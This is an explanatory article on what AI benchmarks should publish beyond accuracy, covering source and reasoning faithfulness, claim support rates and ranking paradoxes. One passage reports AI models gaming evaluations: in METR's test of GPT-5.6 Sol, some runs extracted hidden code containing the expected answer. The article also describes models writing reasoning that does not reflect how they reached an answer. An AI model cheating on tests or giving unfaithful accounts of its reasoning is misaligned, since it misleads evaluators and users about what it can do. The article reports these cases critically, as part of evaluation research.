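# Reporting Standards for AI Benchmarks: What to Publish Alongside Accuracy

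## What a benchmark's accuracy score measures and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring a model's responses. Developers run their models on benchmarks to track progress, and buyers, journalists and regulators use the results to compare models. The result people usually cite is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model got right. Reporting standards cover what else a benchmark's designers should publish alongside accuracy so that readers can tell how far to rely on the model.

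In a widely used definition from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a benchmark is a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers adopts together as a shared way to compare methods. The metric counts successes and failures on individual outputs and combines the counts into a single number. The model with the best number is "state of the art" on the task. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, keeps most of this definition and adds that the test data should be distinct from the model's training data.

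### From an answer to a headline score

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "In what year did the Forth Bridge open?" and the answer key has 1890. The model receives a few documents with the question. It writes that work began in 1882 and lasted eight years, so the bridge opened in 1890. It then answers "1890" and cites a page on the bridge's engineering. That page gives the year work began, but not the year the bridge opened or how long the work took. Suppose also that the model would have answered 1890 whatever reasoning it wrote first, because "Forth Bridge" appeared next to "1890" many times in its training text.

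A grader now compares the reply with the answer key. The simplest graders look for matching text. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a test of how closely models keep to the documents they receive, counts a response as correct if it mentions the reference answer. It also reports a looser version that accepts phrases of similar meaning. *OrbitAI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026), a small preprint on answering questions about a made-up company workspace, uses keyword rules that can also award half marks. Where wording varies too much for rules, designers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. It can treat 1.5 and 3/2 as the same answer, but according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), judge models sometimes pass long responses that are wrong.

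The score depends on the choice of grader. When Gupta and colleagues corrected their rules after the fact and re-marked two responses, their best system's score on 80 questions rose from 83.75% to 86.25%, although the system had not changed. But any grader of this kind, strict or loose, gives the Forth Bridge reply full marks, because it checks only the final answer and not the cited page or the reasoning.

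Accuracy is the share of all questions whose final answer the grader marks correct. The total includes questions on which the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined how popular benchmarks are graded and found that most leaderboards mark an abstention as wrong. But WildBench, one of ten evaluations reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives minimal credit for indicating uncertainty, and the "net score" that Kalai and colleagues describe subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so an abstention scores higher than an error. Benchmarks with deliberately unanswerable questions can count an abstention on those questions as correct. In one *FaithEval* item, the question is whether more Dallas commuters shared cars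 or took public transport in 2009, but the supplied figures are for 2015 only, so the correct answer is "unknown". The supplied page in the Forth Bridge case does not settle the question either, so a model that kept strictly to its documents might well have abstained, and it would have scored zero because the answer key gives 1890.

Accuracy becomes a benchmark's headline score, the one figure used to rank models and quoted elsewhere, largely because a ranking needs one column to sort by. Other documents then repeat the figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of Google's model card (the fact sheet that a developer issues with a model) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which included results on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench, HLE and AIME. These five tests cover science, general knowledge, software repair, expert-level questions and competition mathematics. Someone reading the scores there sees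 the percentage and little else. Benchmark designers also don't fully control which of their figures gets quoted. The same paper notes that people often use accuracy as the headline score for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, despite its designers' intentions.

### Whether the source supports the answer

Source faithfulness means that the documents or images a model received or cites support the claims in its answer. The Forth Bridge reply is not faithful because the source it cites does not contain the opening date.

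This sense of the word developed in research on automatic summarisation, where a system summarises one document and should not add to it. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) treated faithfulness as a problem for machine-written summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues gave the most relevant definitions in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They call a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document, and faithful otherwise. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as supported. They collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from four systems, added the sentences that BBC journalists had written for the same articles, and had three trained annotators mark each summary. Annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google later checked whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were nevertheless true.

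The best system produced faithful summaries for 26.9% of the articles. Another 7.8% of its summaries went beyond the article but were accurate. The remaining two thirds or so were neither faithful nor confirmed as true. Only 23.1% of the journalists' sentences were faithful, a lower rate than the best system's. Maynez and colleagues presumed those sentences were true and did not fact-check them. They attribute the low rate to journalists' use of background knowledge. For example, an article may mention Barack Obama and the office of president separately, and the journalist writes "President Obama". A low faithfulness rate therefore need not mean a high rate of falsehood, although for the machines it mostly did.

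Maynez and colleagues report no consensus on whether a benchmark should penalise additions that are true. They would accept unsupported material in a summary if it is factual and makes the summary better. That seems reasonable for a summary, whose reader wants to understand an event, but it is harder to defend for a citation, which is useful only if someone else can check it.

One machine-written summary from their study shows why a whole answer can be too coarse a unit to check. It described the bid of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election. The year is correct, although the article never mentions it, but there was no Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin. A single verdict on the sentence would hide the difference between the true addition and the invented one. A better unit is the claim, the smallest part of an answer that a reader can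 check on its own. The Forth Bridge reply contains three claims: work began in 1882, it lasted eight years, and the bridge opened in 1890. The cited page supports only the first, and the accuracy score depends only on the third.

All three of those claims are true, which is why support and truth need separate names. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows Huang and colleagues in distinguishing factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the context or instructions that the model received. *FaithEval* makes the same distinction in its introduction but swaps the two labels in its review of earlier work, which suggests that they are easy to confuse.

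An answer can also be supported by its source and still be false. If the supplied page misprinted the year the bridge opened as 1889, a model that answered "1889" would match its source but be wrong. Ming and colleagues built about a thousand questions like this by taking school science questions and having a language model write passages of fabricated evidence for a false answer. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes the magnetic properties of wood, the model is told to use only the passage, and the answer marked correct is "wood is magnetic". The resulting percentage is called accuracy, but it measures how often the model follows a false text. A benchmark counts an answer as correct if it matches the answer key, and whether the key is true depends on what the designers were testing and how careful they were. Keys can also be wrong by accident. Princeton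 University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards institute, describes how errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, can make a system lose marks on tasks it has solved.

A model can also score higher on faithfulness than on correctness. Gupta and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite access to the workspace's documents but not to its task list or chat messages. Over 100 questions, its mean score was 53.0% for correctness and 83.5% for faithfulness. A model can keep to its evidence, admit that something is missing, and still fail to answer a question that it could have answered with the full workspace. These figures come from one run with keyword-based scoring, so they only illustrate the possibility.

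### Whether the written reasoning led to the answer

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. This use of "faithful" comes from attempts to explain the decisions of systems too complex to inspect directly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) traces the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on a distinction that many researchers had blurred, between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately represent the process behind the model's output.

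Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because its persuasiveness hides the fault. They also imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each decision, but picks random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Usefulness to a reader is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure faithfulness.

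The two senses of faithfulness also differ in how easily readers can check them. Anyone can check source faithfulness by comparing the answer with the document, but reasoning faithfulness depends on how the written reasoning relates to the model's computation, which nobody can simply read. For example, "Work began in 1882 and lasted eight years" looks sound above the answer 1890, but rereading it won't reveal that the model reached the answer another way.

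Researchers instead test by intervening in the reasoning. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, inserts a flawed line of reasoning that leads to a different answer and checks how the model's further reasoning and answer respond. In the bridge example, the inserted claim might be that the work lasted ten years, which points to 1892. If the model's further reasoning and its answer both stay at 1890, the insertion had no influence on the outcome. *RFEval* also requires the reasoning and the answer to agree, or the model to explain why they differ. The paper deliberately keeps this definition separate from accuracy and acknowledges that it is a proxy. It tests behaviour because no agreed definition exists and the underlying computation is not readable.

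Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging an explanation as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies the process it explains, so every method will eventually fail a strict standard. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, for instance by model and by task. A faithfulness rate, the share of all answers that pass, partly meets that request, though each answer is still graded pass or fail.

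Small changes to the Forth Bridge reply show that these properties can vary independently. If the model cited a page that has the opening date, the reply would be faithful to its source, but the model still wouldn't have used the arithmetic to reach its answer. If the model instead made up a duration of eight years and really did the sum, its reasoning would be faithful, but the citation still wouldn't support the reply. If it made up ten years and did the sum, its reasoning would also be faithful, but it would reach the wrong answer, 1892, and only this change would alter the accuracy score.

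### Overstated reliability

A benchmark overstates a model's reliability when readers infer from its score something that the score did not measure. "Reliability" here has its everyday meaning, how far a person can depend on the model. Specialists use narrower definitions. An international standard quoted in the Princeton comment defines it as performing "as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions, while in the theory of testing a reliable test gives the same score when repeated. A test that is reliable in this last sense can still mislead by missing part of what it is meant to measure, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes. Such a test lacks construct validity, the match between a test and the ability it is supposed to capture. Where construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025),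 a review of 445 benchmark papers.

If a model scores 90% on a thousand questions like the one about the bridge, 900 of its final answers matched the key on that run. The score does not show that 900 citations check out, or that an auditor could find the model's errors by reading its reasoning. It also does not show whether the model would fail on the same questions in a second attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. These gaps matter most when people use the model outside the benchmark. A user who believes that the model took 1890 from the documents will expect it to do equally well with documents about an obscure bridge that hardly appears in its training text, but the score does not support that expectation.

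The 90% can be correct even when readers draw a mistaken inference from it, and designers can reply that they never invited that inference. But headline figures are repeated without their caveats, so what a benchmark publishes strongly influences what its readers conclude. There are four main views on what benchmarks should publish. One keeps accuracy as the only published figure, because a single number is cheap to produce, easy to compare and a clear target for developers. Another, which Han and colleagues argue for in the case of reasoning, puts faithfulness rates beside accuracy. In its fullest form, it adds the gap between the two and the share of individual claims that the sources support. Kalai and colleagues would change the headline score by stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer and the credit for abstaining. Rabanser and colleagues emphasize whether a system repeats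 its successes and whether its stated confidence matches its results, a view that extends naturally to publishing the statistical error on every score.

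## The case for one headline accuracy figure

The first of the four views requires the least work from a benchmark's designers. Once they have an answer key, marking a new model takes little more effort than running it, and anyone with the same questions can repeat the marking and dispute the result. Checking whether sources support an answer takes more work, because someone has to split the answer into claims and compare each one with a document. Judge models can do this instead, but they make errors.

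A plain outcome score also lets people who disagree about methods settle which one works better. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, a speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on the image-classification benchmark ImageNet, and interest in neural networks surged. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new machine-learning method now gains acceptance largely by beating the previous best score on a relevant benchmark.

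The case for one headline accuracy figure is strongest where a machine can check the outcome. If a program passes a thorough set of tests, its user has little reason to care whether the model's notes record how it wrote the code. Similarly, a theorem holds if proof-checking software accepts its proof, whatever else the model wrote while working on it.

*The Automated Understudy*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, describes OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems it examined. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. The essay also describes an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research group that estimates how long a task, in human working hours, a model can complete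 half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In some runs, the model had extracted hidden code containing the expected answer.

So how a model reaches its answer can matter even when software checks the result. But reporting a faithfulness rate would not fix a broken test, and someone who favours a single figure can fairly reply that accuracy would be enough again if the tests were sounder and the answers better hidden.

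### What a second figure does to a ranking

One accuracy figure puts models in a definite order. Suppose model X has an accuracy of 90% and a claim support rate of 60%, meaning its sources support 60% of the claims in its answers. Model Y has an accuracy of 80% and a claim support rate of 75%. X ranks first on accuracy alone. Ranking the models on both figures requires choosing weights, and which model ranks first depends on those weights.

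| Share of weight on accuracy | Model X | Model Y | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half (equal weights) | 75.0 | 77.5 | Y |
| Three fifths | 78.0 | 78.0 | Tie |
| Two thirds (double weight on accuracy) | 80.0 | 78.3 | X |

If *w* is the weight on accuracy, X scores 60 + 30*w* and Y scores 75 + 5*w*. The two tie when *w* is 0.6, with X ahead above that and Y ahead below it. Whether *w* should be above or below 0.6 depends on what the reader wants the model for, so it can't be determined by measuring either model. Designers who choose the weights after seeing the results can choose which model ranks first.

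Counting how many metrics each model wins avoids the need for weights, but with two metrics, two models can win one each. With three metrics, the results can form a cycle in which each model loses to one of the others. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 language models on accuracy, speed and brevity, using results from the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so none can come first. Searching across such trios of metrics, Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. That figure makes cycles sound more common than they are, because 23 models form 1,771 possible trios and a single cycle is enough for a subject to count.

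Averaging each model's ranks removes the cycles, but adding a model can then change the order of the others. In high school world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models this way and then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had previously outranked. They found similar reversals in 44 subjects. Accuracy on a single set of questions has neither problem, because ordering models by one score can't produce a cycle, and adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores.

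### Zhang and Hardt on diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, study a closely related conflict, between tasks rather than metrics. They treat a multi-task benchmark as an election in which the models are candidates and each task's ranking of them is a vote. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can always turn such votes into a consistent ranking while meeting four modest conditions. The rule must accept any combination of votes, and no single voter may dictate the result. If every voter ranks one candidate above another, the final ranking must do the same, and the order of any two candidates must depend only on how the voters rank those two.

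Rankings by win rate violate the last condition. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, ranks models by win rate, which is how often a model outranks a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C. Four tasks rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Across all head-to-head comparisons, A and B have 10 wins each and C has 7, so A and B tie for first.

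Adding a fourth model, D, breaks the tie for first place between A and B, even though the order of A, B and C stays the same on every task. Nobody would choose D, because B beats it on all nine tasks. But A beats D on only six, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, apparently a slip, but B leads either way.)

Arrow's theorem does not cover benchmarks that average scores instead of ranks, so Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and sensitivity directly. Diversity is 0 when all the tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings are random. Sensitivity is the largest change in the ranking they could cause by altering something that should not affect it. For win-rate benchmarks, they added models from outside the top 20%. For averaged benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that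 task but should not change their order.

The more model rankings differed from task to task, the easier it was to change the overall ranking. The correlation between this diversity and sensitivity, measured by the share of model pairs that swapped places, was 0.96 across the seven benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across the eleven that use win rates. On OpenLLM, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, diversity was 0.82 and the worst reshuffle swapped 54% of the pairs. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike, diversity was 0.13 and the worst reshuffle swapped 12%.

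These are worst cases, because an algorithm searched for the most disruptive changes and could randomise about 99% of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task from the benchmark. But OpenLLM was also fragile under milder changes, since at least one model could still move by 45% of the length of the table when at least half of every task's answers were left intact.

Zhang and Hardt's result only partly supports the case for one figure. By analogy, it is a reason not to merge accuracy with something as different as claim support. But their analysis treats tasks as voters, and a headline accuracy is often itself an average over many tasks, as it is for MMLU, so publishing accuracy alone does not remove the conflict between tasks. The case is strongest for benchmarks with one task, or with tasks so similar that they amount to one.

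### Hardt on what benchmarks can establish

Moritz Hardt, the second author of that paper, has since written a book on benchmarks. Introducing an interview with him in October 2026, Quanta Magazine quotes his description of benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning" and reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. He explains the phrase in an earlier essay, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test questions away. Instead, they put them online and competed on them for years, which should have made the results worthless.

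In the ImageNet era, changing the dataset barely changed how models ranked. Hardt reports that models rank in much the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a far smaller set of tiny pictures. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset, from noisy web data. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the evaluation of any one of them. Agenda Bookshop's description of his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gives the same finding.

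Hardt is less confident about language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what data a model was trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training included more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task data before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) begin by observing that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory orders, even when the benchmarks are meant to measure similar skills. In his essay, Hardt adds that the stability of the ImageNet rankings does not extend to benchmarks with many tasks.

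Hardt's evidence supports using accuracy to rank models, which is what a researcher choosing between two designs needs. It counts against treating a score of 90% as a fact about how the model will perform elsewhere, and Hardt does not argue in the essay that designers should publish accuracy alone. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* suggests that defenders and critics of benchmarks often talk past each other because the defenders have in mind a compass, which only has to point the right way, and the critics a certificate that a system is good enough. A buyer who reads "90%" in an announcement will probably take it as a certificate.

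### When a grounding metric penalises correct inference

Another argument for reporting accuracy alone is that good answers can score poorly on the other figures proposed alongside it. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) came across a case of this while building *AIM*, a system in which several AI agents debate a question about a picture, a sound recording or a video. The agents can exchange written arguments, diagrams of how objects relate, or pieces of the original material, such as part of the picture. Most such systems fix the form of exchange in advance, but AIM chooses a combination for each question.

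Fan and colleagues scored the answers for accuracy and with FaithScore, which measures how well the input supports each claim in an answer. On VQA-v2, a set of questions about images, AIM reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for the best fixed combination, text plus parts of the picture. But AIM's FaithScore was slightly lower, at 0.77 against 0.78. Fan and colleagues explain that FaithScore penalises any claim the input does not directly show, even a correct inference from common sense or cause and effect. If a photograph shows people under umbrellas on a wet street, for example, "it is raining" is a reasonable inference that a strict checker might reject. The researchers warn that pushing the score above a certain level would discourage useful reasoning.

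A difference of 0.01 is too small to be strong evidence, and the explanation for it comes from the people who built the lower-scoring system. Their results for Clotho, a set of questions about sounds, show a clearer difference. AIM was more accurate there than every fixed combination, but its FaithScore was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the best combination. On the other six datasets AIM had the highest FaithScore or tied for it, so the same system was usually best on both measures.

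This metric's strict definition of support is also at fault. Maynez and colleagues, in their study of news summaries, counted anything a reader could infer from the document as supported. A metric that used their definition would not penalise a sound inference if whoever applied it could recognise one. The example is a good reason not to rank models by FaithScore or ask developers to maximise it, but a weaker reason to withhold the figure.

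### Readers who have no answer key

The claim that only the outcome matters assumes that someone can check the outcome. A benchmark's designers can because they have the answer key, and so can a programmer with good tests. But someone who asks a model about a drug interaction or a point of law usually asks because they don't know the answer. They can learn from a 90% accuracy figure that the model got one in ten benchmark questions wrong, but not whether it got theirs wrong. If the reply cites a source that supports it, they can read the source and judge for themselves, but an irrelevant citation doesn't help them check the answer.

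Benchmarks also tend to leave out the work that is hardest to check. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most of them use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, whereas people in a workplace may disagree about whether a job was done well. Experts who spoke to The Markup for *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) complained that users can learn little from popular tests about which kinds of question a product answers reliably. They worried most about companies advertising scores in health care and law. The complaint still applies, even though the models of 2024 are out of date, because it concerns what users can learn from a score, and that doesn't change when models improve.

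### Publishing figures without combining them

The ranking problem arises only when someone merges the figures. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must produce a single ranking, and a table that lists accuracy and claim support in separate columns does not produce one. Readers can still see when one model leads in both columns. When X leads in one and Y in the other, as in the example above, they can choose the model that suits their purpose. A programmer with a good set of tests would probably take X, while a law firm that has to verify every citation might well prefer Y.

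Some sets of metrics do allow a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues looked for a pattern in which the models can be arranged along a single line so that each metric's scores peak at one point and fall away on either side. When this pattern holds, counting how many metrics each model wins cannot produce a cycle. It held in all 57 MMLU subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested, or about 41%. Designers can check their own results for this pattern before merging metrics.

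A leaderboard that needs a ranking can also keep sorting by accuracy and print the other columns beside it. X would still come first, but readers could see its claim support rate of 60. This keeps the ranking definite but takes more work than reporting accuracy alone, because somebody still has to measure support. It also lets developers choose which column to advertise. A company whose model came fifth for accuracy could announce that it leads on support, though a fixed sorting column would limit that.

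## The case for publishing accuracy, faithfulness and claim support together

When a leaderboard lists accuracy and faithfulness only as separate rates, readers can't tell how often the same answer passes both checks. A law firm that has to verify every citation needs that number, because it can't use a wrong conclusion or rely on a right one it can't confirm. To report it, benchmark designers have to keep both results for each answer and publish how often each combination occurs.

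### Four kinds of answer

Suppose graders mark each of a model's 100 answers for correctness and for faithfulness, in either the source or the reasoning sense. Each answer then belongs in one of four cells. The Forth Bridge reply is correct but unfaithful to its source, because the page it cited doesn't contain the year it gave. A reply of "1889" taken from a page that misprints the year is wrong but faithful. The table shows the cells for two invented models, P and Q, and the figures calculated from them.

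| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and faithful | 50 | 30 |
| Correct but unfaithful | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong but faithful | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong and unfaithful | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Faithfulness rate | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy-faithfulness gap | 20 points | 0 points |
| Unfaithful share of correct answers | 37.5% | 50% |
| Joint rate (correct and faithful) | 50% | 30% |

A "gap" between accuracy and faithfulness may mean either accuracy minus the faithfulness rate, in percentage points, or the share of correct answers that are unfaithful. For P, the first is 20 points and the second is 37.5%. A reader who hears of "a 20-point gap" could easily conclude that one in five correct answers is unfaithful, when the proportion is more than one in three.

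Q has no gap at all, yet half of its correct answers are unfaithful. The reason is that accuracy and the faithfulness rate both include the answers that are correct and faithful, so subtracting one from the other removes that cell:

accuracy − faithfulness rate = (correct but unfaithful) − (wrong but faithful)

The gap is zero whenever the two cells on the right are equal, whether each holds 30 answers or none. A reader who saw only the gaps would prefer Q, even though P gives more answers that pass both checks and a smaller share of its correct answers are unfaithful.

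Real data can look much like Q. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled the written reasoning of four models on questions of logic, mathematics, biology and general fact. They looked for signs that a model had justified an answer it had already settled on, or that its steps did not connect to the question or the answer. They found 605 correct answers with faithful reasoning, 185 correct with unfaithful reasoning, 189 wrong with faithful reasoning and 204 wrong with unfaithful reasoning. Accuracy was therefore 66.8% and the faithfulness rate 67.1%, a gap of about a third of a point in favour of faithfulness. But 185 of the 790 correct answers, or 23%, had unfaithful reasoning. (*FaithCoT-Bench* reports that the three categories other than correct and faithful make up nearly 40% of the total, but its own counts give 49%.) The labels depend on people's reading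 of the text, a method that Jacovi and Goldberg warned against, so the 23% is only as reliable as the experts' ability to recognise unfaithful reasoning.

The table also separates wrong answers with faithful reasoning from those with unfaithful reasoning, which accuracy counts the same way. A developer can read faithful reasoning to find the mistaken step, whereas unfaithful reasoning may lead them to fix something that had no effect on the answer. Shen and colleagues found 73 wrong answers with faithful reasoning in their logic questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that people often get wrong, they found 79 wrong answers with unfaithful reasoning. They attribute the difference to models generating plausible explanations when they lack the relevant knowledge.

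The gap can also be strongly negative. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) tested a small open model on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. The model's final answer matched the key 53.5% of the time, while its citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the documents that HotpotQA lists as necessary. Faizan and Alharthi infer that the model often cited the right documents but answered wrongly, and that a smaller but non-zero share of its answers were correct with bad citations. The first inference is sound, but the two scores can't establish the second. The citation score is an average of partial scores, but even if it were a share of answers, correct answers with bad citations could make up anywhere from 0 to 28% of the total.

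### What the two totals leave open

That range follows from a simple limit on the joint rate. Write A for accuracy, F for the faithfulness rate and J for the joint rate, all as fractions of the same answers. Every answer that counts towards J also counts towards A and towards F, so J can't exceed the smaller of the two. For the lower limit, add A and F. The sum counts each correct and faithful answer twice, so the share of answers that pass at least one check is A + F − J. That share can't exceed 1, so J must be at least A + F − 1, and it can't be negative either:

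max(0, A + F − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(A, F)

Given P's totals of 80% and 60%, its joint rate must be between 40% and 60%, and between 25% and 50% of its correct answers must be unfaithful. Q's totals leave a wider range. Its joint rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so anywhere from none to two thirds of its correct answers could be unfaithful.

Multiplying overall accuracy by overall faithfulness gives the share of answers that are both correct and faithfully reasoned only if correct and wrong answers are equally likely to have faithful reasoning. In the data from Shen and colleagues, the product is 45% but the true joint rate is 51%, because the reasoning was faithful in 77% of correct answers and only 48% of wrong ones. Designers also cannot safely use accuracy to predict faithfulness, since Han and colleagues found no significant link between the two after allowing for differences among models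 and tasks.

The two totals narrow the range for J more when one of them is high. If A and F add up to at least 1, that range is as wide as the gap between the larger figure and 100%. A model with 97% accuracy and a 60% faithfulness rate must have a joint rate between 57% and 60%, so between 38% and 41% of its correct answers are unfaithful. On a benchmark where the best models score close to 100%, the totals nearly determine the joint rate for those models. Publishing the joint rate matters most for models and benchmarks in the middle of the scale.

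A benchmark that publishes A and F should also publish the four-cell table, so that readers don't have to work with a range. Graders who have both verdicts on every answer can fill in the table without any further grading. Adding only J, the share of answers that are both correct and faithful, would let readers rebuild it, since A − J of the answers are correct but unfaithful, F − J are wrong but faithful, and the rest are neither. Printing the counts is simpler, and it also shows how many answers each percentage is based on.

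Abstentions need their own row because some grading rules, such as those of *Orbit AI*, can count them as faithful. Under such a rule, a model that declined all 100 questions could score zero on accuracy and 100% on faithfulness. A separate row would show the 100 abstentions.

A benchmark needs separate tables to report whether an answer is faithful to its sources and whether its citations match the documents that influenced it. Besides checking citations, Faizan and Alharthi measured influence by removing one retrieved document at a time and generating the answer again. In their worked example, the question was whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model's citations passed the check, but removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the output noticeably. The number seven means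 little by itself, because their threshold for influence adapts to each question so that about half the documents pass it. But the example shows how an answer can be faithful to its sources even when its citations don't match the documents that influenced it.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Under pass-or-fail grading, an answer with one unsupported detail out of twenty gets the same verdict as an answer with all twenty unsupported. To tell the two apart, graders have to check each claim separately and publish the claim support rate. Two papers from 2023 established the procedures that later work has built on.

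In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into short sentences containing one fact each, and human annotators corrected the results. The original sentences would have been too coarse to label, because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A second group of annotators then compared every fact with the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.

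To turn these labels into a score, Min and colleagues calculate the share of supported facts in each biography and then average those shares:

support rate of an answer = supported claims ÷ all claims in that answer

FActScore = average of these rates over all the prompts that the model answered

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but two patterns in their errors show what a test with short answers can miss. Facts later in a biography had significantly less support than early ones, so grading only the opening line of each biography would have made the models look more accurate than they were. ChatGPT's score also fell from 80% to 16% as its subjects became more obscure.

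FActScore compares claims with Wikipedia, whether or not the model used or cited it. It can tell a reader that a reference work backs the answer, but not that the answer's own citations do. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, test the citations themselves with a benchmark called ALCE. A model answers questions and cites passages of 100 words each. ALCE treats each sentence as one claim, which is coarser than FActScore's unit, and calculates two scores:

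- *Citation recall* gives a sentence 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support it, and 0 otherwise. The score for the response is the average over its sentences.
- *Citation precision* gives each citation 1 if the cited passages together support the sentence and the citation is relevant, and 0 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations still support it without its help.

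A second language model, trained to classify whether one text follows from another, determines whether citations support a sentence. If a model wrote "The bridge opened in 1890" and cited one page with the date and another about Scottish weather, citation recall would be 1 and citation precision would be 0.5. Citation recall is a claim support rate that treats each sentence as a claim. Despite its name, it does not measure how much of the relevant material an answer includes.

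ALCE is strong evidence for publishing claim support alongside accuracy. One of its datasets, ASQA, has ambiguous questions with several correct short answers, and Gao and colleagues score correctness by how many of these a response contains. When ChatGPT wrote from five retrieved passages, it included 40.4% of the expected answers, and its citation recall, the share of sentences supported by their citations, was 73.6%. When ChatGPT wrote from memory and a search tool then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, correctness was almost the same, at 38.3%, but citation recall fell to 26.7%. A report that gave only accuracy would make the two systems look nearly interchangeable.

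Developers can also improve claim support without changing accuracy. When Gao and colleagues generated four responses per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, average citation recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, while correctness stayed at about 40%. Some of that rise was automatic because they selected responses by the same metric they reported, but human evaluators also found the citations better. A leaderboard that reported only accuracy would not show this improvement.

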